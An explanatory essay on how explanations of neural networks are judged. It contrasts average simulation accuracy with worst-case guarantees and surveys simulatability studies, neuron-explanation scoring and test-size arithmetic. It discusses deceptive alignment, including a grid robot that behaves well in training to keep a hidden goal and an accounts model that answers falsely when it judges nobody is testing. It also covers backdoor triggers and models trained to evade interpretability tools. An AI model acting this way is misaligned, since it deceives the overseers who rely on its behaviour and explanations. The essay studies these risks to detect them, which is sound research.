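# Judging explanations of neural networks: simulation accuracy, worst-case guarantees and mechanistic anomaly detection

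## Explanations, their unexplained part, and what worst case means

A neural network is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs score well. The resulting network often works without anyone knowing how, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. An explanation is any statement, in words or in a formal language, of why a network or one of its parts behaves as it does.

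An explanation of a network can be false, or true of only part of the network, so researchers need a way to judge it. A common way is to give the explanation to a simulator, a person or second model that uses it to predict what the network will do, and count the correct predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical end. Counting correct predictions on a test set is a weaker standard than predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

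Suppose a company uses a language model to answer questions about its accounts. The model answers honestly except on one question in 100,000, where its answer contradicts what it has worked out. The only written explanation of the model is "it answers honestly". A simulator who reads this predicts an honest answer every time and is right 99,999 times in 100,000. The explanation is an excellent description of the model's usual behavior, but whether it justifies letting the model approve payments without supervision depends entirely on the one question where the prediction is wrong.

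### The average and the maximum

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and S(E, x) the output that a simulator predicts after reading explanation E. Let d(x) be the error of that prediction: 0 if S(E, x) matches M(x), 1 if it does not. The average-case score is the expected match over a test distribution D, that is, over whatever process supplies the test questions:

$$\text{average score} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,1 - d(x)\,]$$

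The other quantity of interest is the largest error over the set X of all permitted inputs:

$$\text{largest error} = \max_{x \in X} d(x)$$

In the accounts example the average score is 0.99999 and the largest error is 1, which is as bad as it can be.

The average depends on D, but the maximum does not. If a fraudster learns which question brings out the false answer and asks only that question, the average match for that user falls to 0, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. A bound on the largest error would still hold for the fraudster, because it holds for every distribution over the permitted inputs. A quantile is an intermediate measure, the level that the error does not exceed on all but a stated share of inputs. A commenter on the essay *worst case thinking in ai alignment* observes that engineers who run large online services measure delays this way. A quantile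 would not help here, because the explanation's error is still 0 at the 99.9th percentile.

For some uses, good average behaviour is enough. The essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In its formal version, ρ bounds how much any single decision can matter, and k is the delay between collecting data and acting on a retrained model. The goal is for the total result over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. This bound on the shortfall is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

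If a false answer from the accounts model costs 10 euros, the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent per question, and retraining can fix the fault once somebody notices it. If the false answer releases 10 million euros, the expected loss is 100 euros per question. The full 10 million is also lost all at once, and retraining does not recover it.

### Where simulatability came from

The idea of scoring explanations by prediction grew out of an older notion called simulatability, which did not originally involve averages. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. A short decision tree meets this definition, but Lipton pointed out that a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of terms does not, and that a compact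 neural network might be easier to follow than either. This sense of the word is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a human can inspect the whole model at once. A person who can step through every calculation leaves nothing unexplained, but nobody can do this for a large language model.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed testing the explanation rather than the model. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim classed both as simplified experiments that judge an explanation "without a specific end-goal", such as finding errors in a safety-oriented task.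 For a definite application, they wanted experiments on the application itself, for instance with doctors making diagnoses. They gave safety as a reason for wanting explanations, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so such a system is almost never completely testable. They did not claim that simulation tests would solve this problem.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave simulatability roughly its present form. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they score an explanation by how much seeing it changes users' average accuracy. They also changed the counterfactual test so that people predict the model's output on an edited input instead of devising the edit themselves, which makes the test easier to run at scale. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users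 Predict Model Behavior?*, keep this design and use both language models and people as simulators. They treat simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is, and leave open whether the explanation faithfully reports the model's decision process.

The measure was designed to test whether an explanation helps its reader anticipate a model, and an average is a reasonable way to express the result. But an average doesn't show which examples a model gets right, and Lipton had already remarked that people deciding whether to hand over control may care about that as well as how many it gets right.

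### The residual

The residual is whatever an explanation does not account for in a network's behaviour or in its computation. The behavioural and computational residuals can differ greatly in size. For the accounts model, the behavioural residual is one question in 100,000, but the computational residual is nearly the whole network, since "it answers honestly" describes no mechanism. That explanation would fit either a model that looks up the figures and reports them or one that works out what an auditor hopes to hear, provided this matches the figures on the test questions.

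*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a small example of the same difficulty. In a training environment, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. A system that maximises light and a system that maximises button presses behave identically there. For either system, the explanations "it maximises light" and "it maximises button presses" would both reach perfect simulation accuracy. They make different predictions only when the environment changes, for example when somebody unplugs the lamp.

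Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal workings, try to shrink the computational residual. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A residual can still remain, because the breakdown may leave out some of the computation, a description may capture only one of a part's functions, and a test on typical inputs may miss both faults.

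### Three things that can be worst

"Worst case" means a maximum over something, and writers often leave out what. Three different maxima matter for judging explanations.

The simplest meaning of "worst case" is the *worst input*, where the network and the explanation stay fixed and only the input varies. For the accounts model, this is the one question it answers falsely. The worst input is a property of a finished network, and anyone with unlimited time could find it by running every permitted input.

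The *worst residual* is the most damaging thing the unexplained part of a network could be doing, consistent with everything observed. If an analyst has traced 95% of the accounts model's computation and found only honest computation there, the worst residual is the most damaging possibility for the other 5%. If R is a possible residual and M_R is the network that contains it, the analyst has to find the maximum error of M_R over all the R that the evidence permits. The error here can be either the average or the largest error across inputs, so a claim can be worst-case about the residual and average-case about the inputs.

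*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an online essay that ranks interpretability goals by difficulty, makes a closely related distinction. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of a model and understanding it. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a given algorithm anywhere. Safety claims tend to be worst-case claims, because showing that one part is safe does not show that no part is dangerous. According to the essay, deception could sit in the parts nobody has understood, or in the interaction of parts that each look innocent on their own.

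For the *worst weights*, the method of explanation stays fixed and the weights vary, on the assumption that whoever or whatever chose them could take the method into account. An adversary might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Training that rewards looking good under an interpretability tool can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends harm. The tech-tree essay imagines a tool that reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers who train the model until the report changes. If the tool were "robust-to-training", the model really would stop caring about gold coins, but with a weaker tool the model might still care about them in a way the tool no longer detects.

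How pessimistic to be about the weights depends on what selected them. *Worst case thinking in ai alignment* separates two arguments that people often confuse. One is that something is optimising against the analyst, and the other is that most of the available options happen to be bad. If half of the policies that ordinary training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half, since training does not select for harm. That proportion would offer no reassurance if an adversary were choosing the policy. Training on a tool's output falls between these cases, because it selects for whatever passes the tool, though not for harm itself.

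The essay also argues that assuming the worst case can be useful even when it is unrealistic. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure under any milder one. A commenter replies that in machine learning the fully general worst case usually makes a problem impossible, and that there are many choices about which aspect of a situation to treat as worst-case. This is a good reason for each worst-case claim to specify the aspect it covers. A guarantee about every input to one network does not cover other networks, and a large residual may be harmless.

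### Deceptive alignment

The possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves other goals, makes all of this more pressing. Such a model may stop behaving well once it judges that it is deployed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced the term, called deceptive alignment a "hypothetical phenomenon", and set three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must be able to represent that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

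The paper illustrates the incentive with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training favours reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. It makes five runs, and only the first two are training. If the robot heads for B on the first run, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on all three remaining runs, so behaving well in training gets it to B more often.

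The accounts model's one failure in 100,000 shows that it is dishonest, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes from deceptive alignment, since a model can state what it knows to be false without any plan concerning its training. But if the model answers falsely when it judges that nobody is testing it, one in 100,000 is only the rate at which test questions fail to look like tests. After release, the rate could be far higher, up to every question. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal this, because all its questions would come from situations in which the model has a reason to behave.

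Opinions differ widely on how likely deceptive alignment is. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that it is the default outcome of machine learning, while Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the probability below 1% for transformative AI. A reader who agrees with Wheaton has less reason to distrust a good test score because of deceptive alignment, but planted backdoors and ordinary rare failures can occur whether or not Wheaton is right.

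### Which method addresses which worst case

The main approaches to judging or replacing explanations differ in the maximum they deal with.

| Method | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | None of the three; it is an average over test inputs |
| Adversarial search for failures | The worst input, but only in one direction: a search can find a failure and cannot show that none remain |
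| Proof of a bound | The worst input, and the worst residual as well, since a proof must allow for anything it has not ruled out |
| Heuristic argument (an estimate deduced from a computation's structure) | The residual, with a default in place of the worst: quantities count as unrelated until someone points out a relation |
| Mechanistic estimate (a heuristic estimate of behaviour, deduced from the weights) | Inputs that nobody has tested, including rare failures; it yields an estimate and no guarantee about the single worst input |
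| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The worst input at the moment it arrives, and the residual so far as it shows up as a change of mechanism |

The worst weights are the hardest of the three to handle. A proof about a particular network holds no matter who chose its weights, but an adversary may choose weights for which nobody can find a proof. The tech-tree essay places heuristic arguments among methods for models that are not trying to evade inspection, which excludes adversarially chosen weights. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more modest approach. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a method that finds the normal reason for a model's behaviour and then checks, on each new input, whether that reason still applies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds that such a detector need not assume any specific trigger. That matters when somebody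 else chose the weights, because they may be the only one who knows the trigger.

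## How simulation accuracy is measured

Researchers measure simulation accuracy in two settings. The simulator predicts either a whole model's answers to questions or how strongly a single unit inside the network responds to a piece of text. In both settings, the score depends on the inputs the experimenter picks and on the simulator, as well as on the explanation.

### Predicting a model's answers

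A model's explanation of its answer often reveals that answer, so a simulator that predicts the same answer has shown very little. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raised this problem. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoided it by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is simulation accuracy on altered versions of the question, known as counterfactuals.

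In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Someone who reads this explanation will expect GPT-4 to also say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was factually correct but gave a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

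To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten altered questions for it. For the factual questions, human annotators then worked out which answer the explanation implies in each case, using common sense to fill gaps, and set aside any question for which it implies nothing. Let C* be the set of questions that remain, M(x′) the model's answer to question x′, and S(E, x′) the answer that an annotator infers from explanation E. The main score is the share of matches:

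$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\,[\,S(E, x') = M(x')\,]$$

A companion measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in C*. An explanation that applies to many different cases, such as "humans do not consume meat", scores higher than a narrow one, such as "Muslims do not consume pork".

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues considered this low, since a coin toss would get half the answers right. To check that bad explanations lower precision, they made models justify answers the models had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation.

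A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the simulator would have done with no explanation at all. The 2026 experiments described below therefore compare predictions made without the explanation and with it, as Hase and Bansal had done. The procedure typically has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The simulator sees the question, the answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
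3. The simulator makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The model answers the altered question, and the experimenter marks both predictions.

The score is the gain in accuracy between the two predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

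Here A is the simulator's accuracy with or without the explanation. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation did not change overall accuracy, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy.

Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives chest pain during exercise as its reason. The experimenter picks ten similar patients. Without the explanation, the simulator correctly predicts the model's verdict for seven of them. With the explanation, it corrects two of its three mistakes but gets one new patient wrong, because the model also used the patient's age and the explanation left that out. The simulator is now right about eight of the ten. The gain is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the normalised gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third.

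Normalising makes scores comparable when the starting points differ. A rise from 0.9 to 1.0 is a gain of 0.1, but it removes every remaining mistake, so the normalised gain is 1. When the simulator already predicts well without the explanation, however, the denominator is very small, so a few predictions can change the score a lot. Neither the raw nor the normalised score shows that the explanation misled the simulator about one patient, because both record only corrections minus new mistakes.

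### Predicting the activity of one unit

A neuron is a unit of a language model that computes a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. They showed GPT-4 text excerpts with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the description to predict the activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

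EleutherAI, a research group that published cheaper alternatives in July 2024, gives an example of how such a score can make an explanation look better than it is. A unit responds to the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". In the sentence "We won't stop until the next bus stop", with each word counted as one token, the unit's activation might be 8 on the first "stop" and 0 everywhere else. A simulator given the explanation "responds to the word 'stop'" would predict 8 on both occurrences. The correlation over the eight tokens would then be 0.65, whereas the full explanation would score 1.

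Now suppose the test text consists mostly of passages that activate the unit, as it may if the experimenter wants to see the unit active. In 100 tokens, "stop" occurs ten times, nine of them after "don't" or "won't". The same overly broad explanation now reaches a correlation of 0.94. EleutherAI describe this as a bias towards recall, which is the share of a unit's real activity that an explanation covers. The method penalises missed activity much more than low precision, which here means predicting activity where there is none.

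In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. More capable models wrote explanations that scored higher, but GPT-4 still explained neurons worse than people did. According to the project's own summary, which AI Singapore republished in 2024, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

Simulation token by token is also expensive. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million units this way would have cost about $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. Its two replacement methods cost about $2,540 per million units. EleutherAI applied them to features, the units found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once.

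In *detection*, the simulator uses an explanation to classify a handful of passages as activating the feature or not, instead of predicting numbers. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range from weak to strong activation, and 20 random non-activating passages. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages and the share of non-activating passages that the simulator classifies correctly.

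The same explanation of the same feature can get very different scores depending on which non-activating passages are in the test. The explanation "responds to the word 'stop'" leads the simulator to accept all 50 activating passages. If one of the 20 random passages happens to contain "stop", the simulator wrongly accepts that one and rejects the other 19, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975. If all 20 passages instead contained "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop", the simulator would accept every one and balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

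*Fuzzing* checks whether the explanation picks out the right words within a passage. EleutherAI took 70 activating passages for each feature. In 50 of them, they marked the tokens that activate the feature, and in the other 20 they marked the same number of other tokens at random. The simulator has to identify which passages are marked correctly. If someone marks "bus" in the sentence about the bus stop, a simulator with a good explanation of the "stop" feature should classify the marking as incorrect.

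The average score on the two tests had a correlation of 0.61 with the older simulation score, so the tests measure something related to it but far from identical. Fuzzing did not work as intended. EleutherAI found that simulators failed almost completely to reject the wrong markings, even though random markings should be easy to spot. EleutherAI also asked a model to write new sentences that should activate a feature, given only the feature's explanation. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate the feature. Those explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have been too weak to write suitable sentences.

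### Checks that neuron scores fail

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) proposed sanity checks for such metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and found that many commonly used metrics fail them. A high score isn't evidence that an explanation is good if a useless explanation scores almost as high. For example, suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000. Replacing an explanation that matches it exactly with "never active" lowers plain accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but it lowers balanced accuracy from 100% to 50%.

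*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations from the OpenAI project in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. The second test intervened on the neuron to check whether it plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept. The neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their explanations implied.

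The causal result points to a limit of activation scores, which don't measure how the network uses a neuron. A neuron may activate whenever a text mentions Paris without the network using it to answer questions about Paris. Explaining the neuron as a Paris detector would then predict its activations perfectly without explaining how the network answers those questions. EleutherAI found the opposite case, a feature that activates on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks but raises the probability that the next word will be "her" or "she". The best explanation of this feature describes its effect on the output, and a test that matches explanations to input text cannot measure whether such an explanation is accurate.

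### Gains on classification and question answering

The most favourable recent evidence for explanations of a model's answers comes from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets covering topics such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Each question describes a case by a list of features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain, and asks for one of two answers. The altered questions were other real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions and five language models as simulators.

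Self-explanations improved the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, so the explanations removed at most about a third of the simulators' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes are unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. But in the two models for which Mayne and colleagues measured this effect, it accounted for less than half of them. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 36%, whereas a simulator that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78%.

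Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", the study's term for those that led all five simulators to predict the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, so a reader who had believed the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction.

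In January 2026, Hong and Roth also found that explanations improved simulation accuracy, using yes/no questions that need background facts. They asked a weaker and a stronger language model to predict how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B would answer altered questions. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and the stronger one's by about 0.15. Reasoning written before the answer helped about as much as a justification written afterwards. In a smaller study, explanations also helped people predict GPT-4's answers to seven altered versions of each of 50 questions.

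These gains may arise partly because explanations make the simulator answer more often. Hong and Roth let the simulator abstain when it judged that it could not infer the model's answer. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker simulator's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that it often abstained. An explanation could therefore raise its accuracy just by leading it to guess.

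### How much of the gain concerns the model

An explanation can improve a simulator's accuracy in two ways. It may reveal something particular to the model, such as a tendency to give too much weight to age, or it may supply information about the subject that would help anyone predict a competent model's answer. Only the first explains the model in the sense that matters for oversight.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several forms of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. Some explanations were the model's own words. Others named the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, identified by an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures their influence. GPT-5-mini was the simulator, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly. The table gives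 the gain in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
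| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over later justifications is new, since neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study had found a clear difference between them. One case suggests that the advantage might come from facts about the passage, which the simulator could already see. The simulator had to predict the model's answer to a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this help the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

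To test whether a model's reasoning helps predict only that model's answers, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so most of the gain was not specific to Llama.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer, and found the replacements nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, where the difference was largest, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For the Gemma 3 family, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference, which was consistent across all five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.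 On these figures, though, only about four points of the GPT-5 family's gain depend on the model explaining its own answer, so the gain as a whole does not measure how well a model reports its own reasoning.

### Training models to give predictive explanations

If the score is a good measure of explanations, one could train models to raise it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one setting, they added a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Training rewarded reasoning from which a simulator could tell whether removing the cue would change the model's answer, so the reasoning had to report the cue's influence if, and only if, there was any.

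Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this task. On one set of questions, the cues used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, only 35% of the time, so a simulator that always answered "no influence" would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts used the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy when there is an influence and its accuracy when there is none. A simulator that always answers "no influence" scores 0 on this measure because it is wrong every time there is an influence.

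Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On a dataset of logical inference problems, the simulator detected 87% of the influences after training, up from 12%, and raised false alarms less than 3% of the time. Training helped much less in the other setting, where a language model wrote varied questions related to the original and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved as well, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming more consistent and easier to predict, not from better reasoning.

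The skill the models learned was also narrow. Training Qwen3-235B on cues in favour of an answer raised its score for such cues from 34% to 72%, but its score for cues against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the planted cues and the more varied questions. Large gains on planted cues seem to show that a model can learn to report a known type of influence, which is useful for catching that type but is weak evidence about any other.

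### Behaviour from real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set out to test explanations on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on prompts from real conversations and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently led the model to give a range that the code does not produce.

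Each investigation supplies test questions of the form "would this edit change the behaviour?". The correct answer is yes if the rate of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points after the edit, and no if the rate changed by at most 15. The simulator sees the conversation and the proposed edit, with or without an explanation.

The models' own explanations of their behavior did not improve simulation accuracy. This was true for both Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, across five simulators ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the investigators' findings to name causes and the edits that demonstrate them. After training, the models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The models had learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

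A separate experiment in the same study replaced self-explanations with three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped Opus 4.8 predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone, and the same was true for simulators from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they almost never connected the two. One tool describes activations in sentences, and its output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

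Karvonen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model that classifies patients from a short list of features can mention most of the features that might matter, and the altered case changes only one or two of them. A long conversation contains far more possible causes of the model's behaviour. The investigators also selected behaviour for being unexpected, which probably favours cases where the obvious explanation is wrong. Overseers most want explanations of odd behaviour, and the gains on tabular data, though real, are a poor guide to how well a model can explain its odd behaviour in an ordinary conversation.

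### How the test questions change the score

Test designers have to decide how much the altered question should differ from the original. If the two are too similar, the simulator can usually be right by repeating the original answer, but the explanation stops being relevant if they differ too much. In an example of the second problem from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a simulator needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't include.

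The results also vary by subject. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the same models and method produced an average normalised gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. An average over all seven datasets therefore depends on how many of them resemble the diabetes data.

The way questions are altered also affects how much explanations appear to help. In their January study, Hong and Roth altered some questions by replacing a key term with a related one, and others by changing "all" to "some" or by adding a relevant fact. Replacing a term gave the weaker simulator the largest gain in four of six comparisons. For the stronger simulator, changing the quantity word was among the best and most stable methods. Adding a fact left the stronger simulator little room to improve, because the fact already let it predict 63% of the answers without an explanation.

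Some experimenters choose test questions by how hard they are to predict. For their varied questions, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer. Karvonen and colleagues left out edits with an effect between 15 and 50 points. Both choices make comparisons between explanations cleaner, but the resulting accuracy does not estimate how often a simulator would be right about the inputs a model receives in use, where easy and ambiguous cases are both common.

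### How the simulator changes the score

A stronger simulator tends to gain less from an explanation because it makes fewer mistakes that the explanation could correct and more correct predictions that a misleading explanation could overturn. Suppose explanations point to the right prediction 75% of the time and simulators always follow them. A simulator that would be right 60% of the time without them gains 15 percentage points, while one that would be right 85% of the time loses 10. Real simulators do not always follow explanations, but this simple case reproduces the pattern that Karvonen and colleagues found for trained explanations.

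A gain measured with one weak simulator is no evidence that the explanation would help a more capable reader. Mayne and colleagues average over five simulators, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but they note that none of the five was among the most capable models. The simulator's strength also affects scores for internal units. EleutherAI found that larger models gave different detection and fuzzing scores for identical explanations, although the ranking of the explanations stayed similar.

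If the explanations are meant for people, the simulator should predict roughly as people do. Chen and colleagues tested this using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators (0.49) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.50), while GPT-3.5 did considerably worse (0.34). On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, agreement between annotators was only 0.27. They differed so much about what an explanation implied that there was no single human prediction for a simulator to imitate.

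## What a high average score leaves open

The explanation "it answers honestly" omits whatever makes the accounts model answer one question in 100,000 falsely. Adding this mechanism to the explanation can raise simulation accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, because every test question counts equally and the mechanism operates on only one in 100,000.

Ordinary measurement error is far larger than that. If an explanation lets a simulator predict about 80% of a model's answers, roughly the precision that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4, a test of 1,000 questions measures this accuracy with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 percentage points would take 1.6 billion questions. An experimenter can avoid most of this noise by testing both explanations on the same questions and looking only at those where their predictions differ, but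 this works only if the test includes a question that triggers the mechanism.

### How large a test has to be

If a failure occurs at rate p and the n test questions are independent draws, the chance that the test includes at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including the accounts model's failure. If 100 teams each ran such a test, about 99 of them would see a perfect record. A test of 7,000 questions, matching the number of pairs Mayne and colleagues used, would include the failure about 7% of the time.

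A perfect record does limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a perfect record would still occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 questions the bound is about 0.3%. If the company asks the model 10 million questions, a 0.3% failure rate would produce 30,000 false answers, while the true rate would produce about 100. The bound is far above this model's true failure rate, but a model that did fail 0.3% of the time would pass the same test once in twenty attempts.

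| Test questions, all passed | Chance of including a 1-in-100,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | False answers the bound allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.003% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.00001% | 1 |

A larger test can therefore catch false answers that are too rare to show up in a smaller one, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the assurance. To bring the bound down to one false answer over the whole period of use, the company needs three times as many test samples as there will be answers in use.

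Testers are much more likely to find a rare failure if they know which questions to ask. Suppose the false answer always concerns a payment to a new supplier, and such payments make up one question in 1,000. The failure rate among those questions is 1 in 100, so a test of 300 of them would include a failure about 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy helps in a similar way with a feature that is rarely active. Both methods depend on someone guessing which inputs matter. If the false answer concerns tax refunds instead, 300 questions about suppliers will not reveal it.

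### Large effects that barely change the variance

Researchers who explain a network's internal activity often report variance explained, the share of the variation in an activation that their explanation reproduces. This measure squares errors, which gives large ones extra weight, so it might expose a rare mechanism that has a large effect.

Suppose an activation normally varies with standard deviation σ, and on one input in 100,000 a further mechanism pushes it up by 10σ. An explanation accounts perfectly for the normal variation and omits the further mechanism. Relative to the normal variance, the omitted part is

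$$\frac{p\,(10\sigma)^2}{\sigma^2} = 10^{-5} \times 100 = 0.001$$

The explanation still accounts for 99.9% of the variance. It would score 0.9995 on the correlation scale that OpenAI used for neurons. Omitting an effect that occurs at this rate would lower the variance explained by five percentage points only if the effect exceeded 70 standard deviations.

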